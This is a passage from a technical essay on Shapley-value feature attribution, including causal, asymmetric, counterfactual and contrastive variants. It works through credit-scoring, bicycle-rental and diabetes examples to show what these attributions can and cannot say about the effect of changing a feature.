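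Nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method, so the result is more relevant to practice than the theorem. But it covers only neural networks, and doesn't show how attributions would perform on nearly additive models, where they should do much better according to the derivation above.

Bilodeau and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to judge how eligibility criteria affect the results of cancer trials, with the criteria as the players. Anyone who drops a criterion because its Shapley value is close to zero is predicting that the trial's result would be much the same without it. That prediction may be wrong if the criterion helps in some combinations and hurts in others, because the average can then be zero while the effect in the actual trial is large. The opposite error is also possible when two criteria exclude the same patients. Like the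 beetle's two mutations, both receive credit, although dropping either one alone changes nothing.

### Running the model instead

An analyst could repeat the trial analysis without the criterion and look at the result. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs it concerns. The credit applicant could learn which of the three programs in the table she is dealing with from a single run with an income of 0.8, but not from any analysis of her attributions.

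Broader questions, such as whether any change within a given range would improve an outcome, need more runs. If at least 1 percent of the possible changes would improve it, the probability that 300 random trials miss all of them is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated evaluation of this kind, and calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90 percent. By comparison, an exact marginal attribution calculation with only ten features and 100 background cases takes about 100,000 runs.

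Evaluating the model directly requires access to it, which an applicant with only a letter from the lender doesn't have. It also requires a definite question, and many people turn to attributions because they don't yet know what to ask. Attributions can still suggest which inputs to try first, and a wrong suggestion does little harm if someone then checks it by running the model.

### Knowing more about the model

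Another reply is that users usually know something about the program. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how much this knowledge helps. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. They call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of inputs, the remaining models can label the sample in fewer different ways than the models kept at the first step.

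By this standard, marginal Shapley values are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. With enough splits, a tree can treat the applicant's neighbourhood separately from everyone else's and offset the difference elsewhere, much as the second and third programs do. The values remain uninformative even if the user receives any finite number of explanations instead of one. They become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

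Some other explanation methods have the same problem. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and so are counterfactual explanations, which give the closest input with a different outcome. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvatures are known to be small. For counterfactual explanations, a known limit on how fast the output can change is enough.

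However, an explanation is informative if it rules out some behaviour, which is much less than predicting the effect of a particular change. The applicant can conclude more if she knows more about the model. If she knows that her lender's formula is linear, she can divide her attribution of 5 by her distance of 0.5 from the average income and get the exact slope, 10 points per unit. If she knows only that the score never falls as income rises, she can rule out the second program in the table. But then she already knows that a higher income can't hurt her, and the attribution adds nothing to that.

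Whoever builds the model can choose a type whose attributions do predict effects. For example, gradient boosting with trees that make only one split each produces an additive model, so differences between its marginal attributions are exact effects on its output. A lender could choose such a model and tell applicants that it is additive. Günther and colleagues similarly suggest accompanying an explanation with information about how simple or stable the model is.

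### Adding interaction terms

If interactions are the problem, one could report them separately. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which gives credit to groups of features as well as to single ones. For x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), it gives 0 to each feature alone and 6 to the pair. It splits the stall's 100 euros into 20 for the baker, 40 for the coffee seller and 40 for the two together.

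With two features, this fully corrects Sarpong and Commey's claim. The loss from resetting a feature is the sum of all the terms that include it, which is 0 + 6 = 6 for either input of the product and 20 + 40 = 60 for the baker. Ordinary Shapley values don't show these sums because they divide each joint term equally among the features in it.

A full list of interaction terms has one term for every group of features, which means more than a million terms for 20 features. Keeping only the terms for single features and pairs leaves 210, but the sums are then no longer guaranteed to be exact. Interaction terms also don't determine the effect of adding one unit to a feature. The inputs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (0.5, 12) all have the terms 0, 0 and 6, but one more unit of x₁ adds 3, 6 and 12 to the output, respectively.

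Some recent methods therefore start from a specific change. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) takes an actual input and an alternative one, divides the move between them into small steps along each feature, and treats the steps as players. It can then divide an interaction according to how the output behaves along the way, whereas the ordinary method would split it equally. This makes it clear which change the attributions refer to. However, running the model on both inputs already gives the total effect of that change, and the attribution only divides it.

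*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) addresses the problem that the features with the highest attributions are often not the ones that need to change to reach a desired outcome. It pairs actual cases with desired ones and uses the resulting Shapley values to choose a small set of edits. Adapting the Shapley game in this way implies that attributions measured against a population average don't show which features to change.

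### What a zero attribution permits

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several things an attribution of zero could mean: the program's output may not depend on the feature, the feature may carry no information about the outcome, or an intervention on the feature may have no effect. They also stress that, although the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, the converse does not hold. A feature that receives zero may have added a lot to some coalitions and subtracted as much from others.

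With a small change to the product model, a feature can have an attribution of 0 even though changing it changes the output. Let f = x₁ · x₂ − 1.5 · x₁, with independent features that average 0. At the input (2, 3), the output is 3. Including x₁ before x₂ lowers the expected output by 3, and including it after x₂ raises the expected output by 3, so its attribution is the average, 0. Yet adding one unit to x₁ while x₂ stays fixed raises the output by 1.5. Conditional values give the same attribution because the features are independent.

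A model's output can clearly depend on a feature even if that feature's marginal Shapley value is zero for every case in the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs an example using ring-shaped data. Researchers often average the absolute attributions over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages, so they could discard a feature that the model uses.

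In a simpler version, only the cases (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) occur, equally often, and the model is f = x₁ · (1 − 4x₂²). The output equals x₁ in all four cases. But the marginal calculation also runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 1), where the output is −3. For the case (1, 0), x₁ contributes −1 if it is added first and +1 if it is added second. These contributions average to zero, so x₂ receives the entire output of 1. The value for x₁ is zero in the other three cases too. An analyst who discarded x₁ on this evidence would lose the only feature that distinguishes (1, 0) from (−1, 0).

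Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a feature can be discarded if its marginal value is zero for every combination of values that the features can take separately, including combinations that never occur together. In the four-point example, the value of x₁ at (1, 1) is −2, which shows that the model depends on x₁. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data independently before calculating the attributions. A small average attribution over the shuffled data then guarantees that removing the feature has little effect. This guarantee holds for the output of Kernel SHAP, even if it approximates the exact Shapley values poorly.

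The unrealistic inputs that distort explanations of individual predictions are necessary here, because the question is about the program's behaviour on every possible input, realistic or not. The results call for some caution, since the method will also keep a feature that matters only for impossible combinations of values.

Conditional Shapley values support fewer conclusions about the effect of a change, because even a feature that the program ignores can receive a nonzero attribution. An attribution of zero means that learning the feature's value does not change the best guess at the prediction on average over the orders in which features can be learned. This can happen even if the guess changes in some orders, because those changes can cancel.

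Some Shapley values divide a model's predictive accuracy instead of a single prediction. If each set of features is given its best possible predictor, adding a feature can't reduce accuracy, so contributions can't cancel and a value of zero means the feature never improves accuracy. But a feature can have a positive value even when the full model doesn't need it. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is available, X₁ adds nothing. If X₁ and the random noise added at each link all have variance 1, the three features together explain 3 units of the outcome's variance, and X₁'s Shapley value is still one third of a unit. Someone choosing which measurements to pay for could drop X₁ without losing accuracy.

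Causal Shapley values, which fill in absent features as they would be after a real-world intervention on the known ones, have a similar one-way guarantee. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature receives zero if intervening on it never changes the expected output, no matter which other features are already set. The guarantee would fail without the last condition. In the product model, if neither feature affects the other, setting x₁ alone never changes the average output, because x₂ averages to 0, yet x₁ receives 3 at the input (2, 3). The converse again fails, because a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel and leave it with zero. Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out cancellation for causal values, and of no evidence that it is common in practice.

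## Intervening on features in the real world

If the credit applicant typed a different education into the form, her score would stay at 5. If she had actually had less education, she might also have earned less, and the program does use income. Marginal Shapley values leave out this second route. Heskes and colleagues include it by applying the do-operator to the features themselves:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

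For causal Shapley values, the intervention sets the actual features in the coalition S, and the absent features take the values they would have afterwards.

When the causal graph is available and no hidden factor affects more than one feature, the calculation is straightforward. Software goes through the absent features in causal order, draws each one from its distribution given its direct causes, and runs the model on the result. Setting a feature therefore changes its effects but not its causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* illustrates this with the age, education, seniority and salary of employees. Conditioning on the observation that an employee has a degree may shift their expected age. Granting them a degree can't change their age, but it may change their seniority.

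### Direct and indirect effects

When feature i joins a coalition, the program receives the person's own value of i instead of a random one, and the features that are still absent may shift in response. Heskes and colleagues separate the two changes by making them one after the other. Writing X_rest for the features that are absent even after i has joined, they define

direct effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)] − v(S)

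indirect effect = v(S ∪ {i}) − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The direct effect is the change in the model's expected output when feature i is set and the absent features keep the distribution they had before. The indirect effect is the further change that occurs because setting feature i shifts that distribution. In each order, the two effects sum to the feature's whole contribution, so averaging each effect over the orders gives two numbers per feature.

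Suppose that education raises income and that the applicant's education joins first. If the program is given an education of 1 while everyone's income stays the same, the average score stays at 0, so the direct effect is 0. Incomes then rise to an average of 0.8, which raises the average score to 8, so the indirect effect is 8. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects, and Heskes and colleagues object that they therefore leave out root causes, such as genetic markers, that affect a prediction only through other features.

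### Four causal structures behind the same records

The lender's records show that education and income go together, but not why. Heskes and colleagues compare four possible structures, which in the credit example are:

- Chain: education raises income.
- Fork: income pays for education.
- Confounder: family background raises both, and neither affects the other.
- Cycle: each raises the other, for instance when people spend higher earnings on courses that lead to better-paid jobs.

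Only v({education}) differs between them. It is 8 in the chain and the cycle, where setting education changes income, and 0 in the fork and the confounder, where it does not. The value for income alone is 5 throughout. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by one of Heskes's co-authors, tabulates what each method gives for each structure. With the applicant's numbers, and education listed before income, the table becomes:

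| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Conditional | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (8, −3) | (0, 5) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Symmetric causal | (4, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (4, 1) |
| Asymmetric causal | (8, −3) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (4, 1) |

The symmetric methods average over both orders. The asymmetric ones put known causes first, and average over both orders when neither feature is known to cause the other. The two causal methods are the only ones that credit education when it affects income and give it no credit when it doesn't.

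Symmetric causal and conditional values agree in the chain because this program ignores education. If the program used education as well, only the conditional values would also credit income with the information it gives about education.

### Half the effect of her education

Assume that the chain is correct and that income follows the equation

X₂ = 0.8 · X₁ + U

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's income. The applicant has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.5, so her U is −0.3. If she had had average education and the same other circumstances, her income would have been 0.8 · 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 and her score −3. Her score would have fallen by 8 points, yet the symmetric causal value for education is 4.

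The attribution falls short of the real effect, even though the graph, equation and arithmetic are correct, because half the weight goes to the order in which income joins first. Her income is then already fixed when education joins, so education cannot affect the score. In her actual life, nothing would have held her income fixed if she had had less education. The shortfall also grows with the number of recorded steps between education and the score. If the lender also recorded occupation, and education raised income only through occupation, education would have to join before both of them to contribute anything. That happens in a third of the orders, so its attribution would drop to 2.67, while the real effect would still be 8.

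Heskes and colleagues write that each contribution aims to estimate the feature's total effect on the prediction. That is too strong for symmetric values. The asymmetric value of 8 does match the counterfactual here, but only because education has the same effect on everyone. If it raised income by 1.6 for half the population and not at all for the other half, the average would still be 0.8 and the asymmetric value would still be 8, even for an applicant who would have earned just as much without her education. The −3 for income compares her income with 0.8, the typical income after an education of 1. Lowering her income to the population average of 0 would lower the prediction by 5 points, not raise it by 3.

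Heskes and colleagues' reasons for choosing between the two versions come mostly from psychology. According to one theory, people judge causation by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over both orders. According to others, people mainly credit or blame the root cause in a sequence of events, as asymmetric values do. These reasons bear on whether an explanation will seem natural, not on whether the attribution equals the effect of a change.

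### Putting causes first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) introduces asymmetric values by dropping the symmetry axiom. When two features carry identical information about a prediction, that axiom forces an equal split, even if one completely determines the other and a user would rather credit the cause. Keeping only the other three axioms allows any set of weights on the orders. A "distal" weighting, the kind in the table above, favours root causes, while a "proximate" weighting puts effects before their causes. An analyst who knows a single causal relation can use it to exclude some orders and weight the rest equally, so the method doesn't require a full causal graph.

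Frye and colleagues tried the distal weighting on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features and averaged the attributions over many people, which divides the model's accuracy among the features. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percent of the accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses. Because the method conditions by observation, the result still shows only what sex reveals. The method would credit sex in the same way if a hidden common cause produced the association.

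The proximate weighting suits a question about discrimination. Frye and colleagues generated two sets of college admissions. In one, the college admitted 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the other, unrecorded referrals also favoured men, and the rates were 64 and 36 percent. Symmetric Shapley values could not separate the two cases. When department always came before gender in the ordering, the value for gender was zero in the first dataset and clearly above zero in the second. This works because the question is how much gender adds once the department is known.

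Dropping symmetry introduces a kind of instability that Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. For the case (0, 1), the output is 1 and the average is 1/2. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, so whichever feature is added second receives the entire difference, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4. Now suppose an analyst declares that the first feature causes the second, but with a strength of zero. The data and the model are unchanged, but only one order is now allowed, so the asymmetric attributions jump to 0 and 1/2. Symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 and change gradually if the causal link becomes stronger. Heskes and colleagues saw the same jump in trained neural networks, and they recommend asymmetric values only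 where there is a clear order in time. Neither version predicts the effect of a change here, since flipping either feature alone takes the output from 1 to 0.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to both versions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* and instead treat the arrows of the causal graph as the players. Each feature's attribution comes from its outgoing arrows, and an arrow into a feature must join the coalition before the arrows out of it. In the credit example, the arrow from education to income therefore always joins before the arrow from income to the score, and the attributions are again 8 and −3.

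Their own example shows that this repair does not always work. The second feature is the first plus a separate random influence, and the output is the larger of the two features. For the input (1, 2) and a baseline of zero, symmetric causal values give the first feature 3/4 and the second 5/4, while the new method gives them 3/2 and 1/2. If the first feature had been 0 and the separate influence had stayed at 1, the output would have been 1 instead of 2. The first feature's actual effect is therefore 1, and neither method gives that value. Sun and colleagues do say that they aim to divide up one prediction, not to estimate a causal effect.

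### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues tested causal Shapley values on bicycle rental data from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. They trained a model built from decision trees on the long-term trend, two variables for the time of year, and four for the weather (temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity). They assumed a causal order of trend, then season, then weather.

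On 10 October 2012 the temperature was 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 °C and the prediction was 6,241. Marginal values explained the two days almost identically, crediting nearly all of the effect to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October in Washington and mild for December. Asymmetric values mostly credited the season. Symmetric causal values credited both season and temperature, and gave a different explanation for each day.

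Heskes and colleagues consider the symmetric explanation the most natural. They cite norm theory, a psychological account by Kahneman and Miller in which people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. This is an advantage for the passive reading, because a mild December day differs from the average day in two ways. However, the case has no correct answer to compare the explanations with, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies. A rental company that wants the model's prediction for 3 December at 8 degrees can enter that temperature into the model and doesn't need any of the three attributions.

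### What the analyst has to know

A complete causal model is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues propose a method that needs less information. The analyst sorts the features into groups, with causes in earlier groups and effects in later ones. For each group of several features, the analyst also states whether the remaining dependence among them comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. Setting one feature leaves the others in its group unchanged if the dependence comes from a hidden common cause, but if it comes from mutual influence, the others change as they would under ordinary conditioning. Every interventional average then reduces to averages that can be estimated from the records, and Heskes and colleagues needed only a small change to the shapr package to compute them.

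Under this scheme, causal values equal marginal values if all features form a single group with a hidden common cause, and conditional values if the features in that group influence each other instead. Anyone who interprets marginal or conditional values as the effects of changing features in the real world is therefore making a strong causal assumption without stating it.

The scheme cannot represent the most plausible account of education and income, in which education raises income and family background raises both. Suppose 0.5 of the 0.8 comes from education's effect and 0.3 from background. Setting education to 1 would then raise the average score by 5 points, and the symmetric attributions would be 2.5 and 2.5. None of the scheme's available choices gives a rise of 5. Placing education before income gives 8, and placing them in one group gives 8 or 0.

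Better software couldn't recover the 5 from the lender's two columns either. A causal quantity is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it. Here they don't, because a split of 0.5 and 0.3 produces the same records as a split of 0.2 and 0.6. If the lender also recorded family background, it could compare people with the same background and then average over backgrounds. The causal values would then be identifiable, provided no other common cause was missing.

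### Whether a model's explanation should depend on the world

The four structures concern one program, one applicant and one set of records, so a critic can reasonably say that an explanation of the program should be the same under all of them. Janzing and colleagues' separation of inputs from features leads to this position. The objection matters in practice because researchers may disagree for years about how much education itself raises income. Under causal Shapley values, two lenders with identical software could give the same applicant different explanations because they had consulted different economists. A lender that preferred not to mention education could assume that education and income have a common cause, and inspecting its program would not reveal an error.

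Frye and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that incorrect causal relations would negate the benefits of their method and that an expert should check the relations before anyone uses them, but they regard this as a trade-off for flexibility rather than a flaw. One precaution is to repeat the calculation under several causal graphs. Bucur mentions a study of social conditions and the spread of COVID-19 that considered three plausible ones. Repeating the calculation shows how much the results depend on the graph, but it can't identify the correct graph.

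However, some questions are about the world, whether or not the explanation makes this explicit. An applicant who asks what effect her years of study had on her score is asking about the studying itself, not a field on a form. If the program uses income but ignores education, answering "none" assumes that education has no effect on income. The critic's argument therefore holds for claims about the model but not for claims about the world.

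A lender could serve both by reporting the parts separately. The program adds 10 points per unit of income, which anyone with access can check by running it. The lender believes that each unit of education raises income by 0.8 units, which the applicant may dispute. Multiplying the two gives the 8 points. A single attribution of 4 hides both numbers and is not their product.

### From predictions to outcomes

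Jung and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2022, the do-Shapley value. Its value function is

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

where Y is an actual outcome, such as whether the applicant repays the loan, and not the output f of a scoring program. As Sun and colleagues point out, this is the main difference from causal Shapley values. Anything that does not cause the outcome, directly or through other variables, receives zero. A feature on which a lender's program relies heavily could thus have a do-Shapley value of zero for repayment, if it merely accompanies the real causes.

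The original method was hard to use because it required answering a separate causal question for each of up to 2ⁿ coalitions. Each question needed its own formula in terms of the recorded data, with separately trained models for the parts of the formula. Parafita and colleagues replaced all this with one trained causal model. It has an equation for each variable, and the equations are fitted so that together they reproduce the observed data. To answer a question about an intervention, the analyst overrides the equations of the features in S and samples from the rest. If the question is identifiable, any model with the correct graph and a perfect fit to the data gives the right answer, even if its equations differ from the real ones.

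They also found a way to skip many coalitions. If A affects the outcome only through B, then setting A makes no difference once B is fixed, so v({A, B}) equals v({B}) and needs no separate calculation. In tests on random graphs, this made the computation about ten times faster than evaluating every coalition separately. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that checking single features is enough to verify identifiability, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of more than a million.

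The analyst still has to supply the causal graph. Parafita and colleagues assume that it is known and say that their method is sensitive to mistakes in it. In their synthetic test, the estimates improved as the causal model fitted the data better, but every model had the correct graph, so the test doesn't show how much a wrong graph would worsen the estimates.

Do-Shapley values also describe an average. They sum to the expected outcome if someone set people's features to the applicant's values, minus the overall average. If the applicant has a 90 percent chance of repaying but defaults, her do-Shapley values explain the 90 percent, not the default. Parafita and colleagues can assign the gap between the two to random noise if the noise is simply added to the outcome and no hidden factor affects both the outcome and a feature.

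### Explaining one case

Explaining an individual event requires counterfactuals, which hold fixed everything particular to that case. In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) use counterfactuals to explain sudden changes in the number of advertisements that a search engine matched to each query. They ask how a day's figure would have changed if some inputs had kept their values from a reference day while the day's random influences stayed the same. Shapley's rule then divides the total change among the inputs.

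Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use a random member of the population as the reference. For a set of features Z, they calculate how far a person's outcome would drop, on average, if the features in Z had taken the reference person's values and all her own unrecorded circumstances had stayed the same. They then use Shapley's rule to divide these drops among the features, and call each feature's share a counterfactual Shapley value.

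The counterfactual Shapley value uses exactly the right counterfactuals, but averaging over orders halves the applicant's 8-point effect, as before. In the chain, replacing her education lowers her score by 8 on average, replacing her income lowers it by 5, and replacing both also lowers it by 5. Education therefore contributes 8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its counterfactual Shapley value is 4.

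An example from Sharma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A system crashes when its load reaches 0.9, and three inputs that have just switched on add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load. Their rule gives the third input 2/3 of the credit for the crash and the others 1/6 each. But switching off the third input alone would not have prevented the crash, because the other two add up to 0.9.

Counterfactual values do improve on population averages in another respect. If an applicant's circumstances are fully known and her income would have been the same without her education, her education receives 0 credit. The interventional rules give her the same credit as everyone else. Lee and colleagues test this on images of coloured digits, where colour is strongly related to digit but every zero is white. They trained one classifier on the colour images and another on greyscale versions. Observational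 Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Interventional values correctly gave colour no credit in the greyscale classifier, but in the colour classifier they credited it even for images of zeros, where changing the hue has no effect. Only the counterfactual values for colour were consistent with 0 both in the greyscale classifier and for images of zeros in the colour classifier.

"Consistent with" is the appropriate phrase because Lee and colleagues could calculate only a range for each counterfactual value. Data on what people did, or even on what happened after interventions, generally fit several answers about what would have happened to a particular person. For the credit applicant, the range could run from no effect to a large one.

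### The breakfast that seemed to prevent diabetes

The methods so far intervene on every feature in a coalition. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that this fails when the features are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are. In their example a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + U

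where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random variation. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Yet conditional Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes.

Collider bias causes the negative attribution. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes (here breakfast and diabetes), and observing it creates an association between those causes. When the reading is high, a large breakfast explains it and makes diabetes less likely. At a reading of 133, the probability of diabetes is about 50 percent with a breakfast of 60 and about 17 percent with a breakfast of 70. The negative attribution therefore correctly describes a good diagnostic program, which should lower its estimate when someone enters a larger breakfast, but it would be absurd as advice to eat more.

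Martin and Haufe keep the feature under study as an observation and intervene on the others, which they call its context. The contribution of feature j in the context S is

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If someone set a patient's glucose artificially, the reading would not be evidence about diabetes, so there would be no such evidence for breakfast to explain away. Breakfast therefore receives a value of zero, and glucose keeps its positive value. In a second synthetic example, conditional values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new values reversed this.

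Intervening on everything would not have worked for this purpose. Neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes in the example, so do-Shapley values for the disease are all zero. Martin and Haufe say that Heskes and colleagues' method, causal Shapley values, also gives all zeros, but that holds only if the method is used to explain the disease itself instead of the model's output. Causal Shapley values for a diagnostic program must add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so they can't all be zero.

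The new values lack that property. For the patient with a reading of 133 and a breakfast of 60, the probability of diabetes is 35 percentage points above the average of 15 percent, but the cc-Shapley values sum to only about 24 points. They also don't show what would happen if someone changed a feature. Glucose gets credit because it is evidence of diabetes, but lowering it would not remove the disease. Like the other methods, this one requires the causal graph, and Martin and Haufe's formulation is practical only for a few features.

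### Explaining the effect of an action

*CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, August 2026) starts from declared actions instead of features. Each action has a baseline level and a target level, such as not offering a training course and offering one. A coalition's value is the expected real outcome for people with a given profile when the actions in the coalition are at their target levels and the others are at their baselines. Shapley's rule divides the effect of taking all the actions together among them. An action's Causal Attribution Score is its share of the total, ignoring signs.

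Naming both levels removes an ambiguity in all the earlier methods, which compare a person's value with an unknown or random one. Each contribution is exactly the effect of taking that action alone if the actions don't interact; otherwise, it is the action's effect averaged over combinations of the other actions, as with any Shapley value. Georgiades and Varnava add that someone choosing an action must look at the signed effects, since a harmful action could have a share of 60 percent.

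In simulations with three interacting actions, their score had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 for shares based on the effect of each action alone. The difference disappeared when the actions did not interact. But the test used the Shapley division itself as the correct answer, so it shows that their procedure estimates the division well, not that the division is more useful than the separate effects.

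They also adapted the score to identify which characteristics of people explain differences in the size of an effect. In one dataset of 9,915 people, the action was eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, and the outcome was net financial assets. Having an individual retirement account was the second most important feature for predicting assets, but only the seventh for explaining how much eligibility changed them. The other dataset came from an experiment in Pennsylvania on bonuses for unemployed people who found work. Having exactly one dependent ranked thirteenth for predicting the length of unemployment, but second for explaining the effect of the bonus.

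These rankings separate two questions that people can easily confuse when they read ordinary SHAP values. Georgiades and Varnava caution that the rankings do not show what would happen if someone's age or number of dependents changed. The rankings also depend on an estimate of the effect for each kind of person, which can be unstable. For a typical participant in Pennsylvania, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main analysis but averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

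## Acting on an attribution

Suppose the lender whose formula is 10 · X₂ grants loans only to applicants who score at least 7. An applicant with education 1 and income 0.5 scores 5, so the lender refuses her, and she asks what to change. Running the program on other inputs shows that an income of 0.7 would be enough and that no change to the education field would help. Her marginal attributions are 0 for education and +5 for income. If she read them as advice, she would take her income to be a strength, although only a higher income would get her the loan.

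The attributions are correct. They compare her with the average applicant, who scores 0 and whom the lender would also refuse.

### Setting features to their averages

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports an experiment that appears to show that attributions can still guide applicants. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a website where people lend to one another, to predict whether a borrower would default. The features included age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features once by conditional Shapley value and once by marginal Shapley value. They set the highest-ranked feature to its average, then the next, and so on for up to ten features. After each step they recorded the predicted log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default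 to the probability of repayment.

The log-odds fell much further when the ranking was based on the marginal values. Chen and colleagues conclude that applicants can use these values to drastically change their predicted likelihood of getting a loan.

The algebra makes this result almost certain in advance. A logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so each marginal value is again φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and setting feature i to its average μᵢ changes the log-odds by exactly −φᵢ. After k steps, the log-odds have fallen by the sum of the marginal values of the k features changed. If the features are changed in order from the largest marginal value to the smallest, no other order can produce a larger fall after any number of steps, so a ranking by conditional values could at best have tied. Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge this by explaining that, for a linear model, the marginal ranking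 starts with the feature whose replacement changes the output most.

A second applicant at the same lender illustrates the test. Her education is −1 and her income is −0.5, so her score is −5. Her conditional values are −4 for education and −1 for income, and her marginal values are 0 for education and −5 for income. If she followed the conditional ranking, she would first set her education to the average, which would not change her score, and then her income, which would raise it to 0. The marginal ranking puts income first. This is an advantage for someone who can edit any field of the form, but the experiment's scoring rule was the marginal value itself.

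Applicants cannot change their features the way the test does. Nobody can set their age, one of the LendingClub features, to the average. The test also holds every other feature fixed. If education raises income, as in the causal chain behind causal Shapley values, one more unit of education would raise the second applicant's income from −0.5 to 0.3 and her score from −5 to 3. Under the test, the same change in education would not improve her score.

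The average income is also an odd target. The first applicant already earns more than the average, so setting her income to it would lower her score by 5 points. The same change would bring the second applicant only to 0, which is still a refusal. Once features interact, an attribution no longer exactly matches the effect of replacing a feature, and the negative results of Bilodeau and colleagues apply to that case.

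### Compared with whom?

The first applicant's trouble arises because they are compared with everyone. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) propose treating the comparison group as part of the question. They draw on the idea from psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so it makes sense to compare it with essays that got an A−.

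Baseline Shapley fills in absent features from a single reference case r, so its attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the model's outputs for x and r. Marginal Shapley values are averages of these attributions over a group of references, a fact that Merrick and Taly build on. An ordinary SHAP calculation therefore already contains many comparisons with particular people, and an analyst can choose which people to include.

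Their example is a high-income borrower whom a LendingClub model scored at 0.28 for risk of default. The model consisted of decision trees and used five features. Merrick and Taly assumed a cut-off that accepts 15 percent of applications, which meant a refusal. They computed the attributions against all applicants and then against accepted ones only:

| Comparison group | Average score | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
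|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Merrick and Taly are right that the first row would mislead someone into thinking that credit score, income and debt ratio did not matter for the refusal, but the change between the rows is smaller than their description suggests. Recently opened accounts come first in both rows by a wide margin. Some increase in the attributions was also inevitable, because the gap to be divided grew from 0.14 to 0.23.

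The choice of comparison group matters more for the first credit applicant. If incomes are normally distributed, the people this lender accepts have an average income of about 1.29 and an average score of 12.9. Compared with them, her income receives 5 − 12.9 = −7.9 points instead of +5. It is therefore true both that her income raised her score and that it lowered it, but either statement is misleading without its comparison group.

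An average over references can also hide disagreement among them. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, because large positive and negative values had cancelled out. In more than 60 percent of the comparisons with individual references, the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value. When they used a random sample of 100 references, the hour's average attribution was −10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −36 to 15. Kernel SHAP's official software at the time displayed a warning when users supplied more than 100 references. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of attributions, or grouping references that produce similar attributions, before trusting an average.

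Under the contrastive reading, the sum of the attributions is exactly how much the output would change if someone replaced all of x's inputs with those of the reference. The separate attributions do not have this meaning, because they still average over coalitions. The reading also does not imply that the applicant could become like the reference. An accepted applicant with an income of 3 is a legitimate comparison, but not a useful example for the applicant to follow.

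### Comparing with nearby accepted applicants

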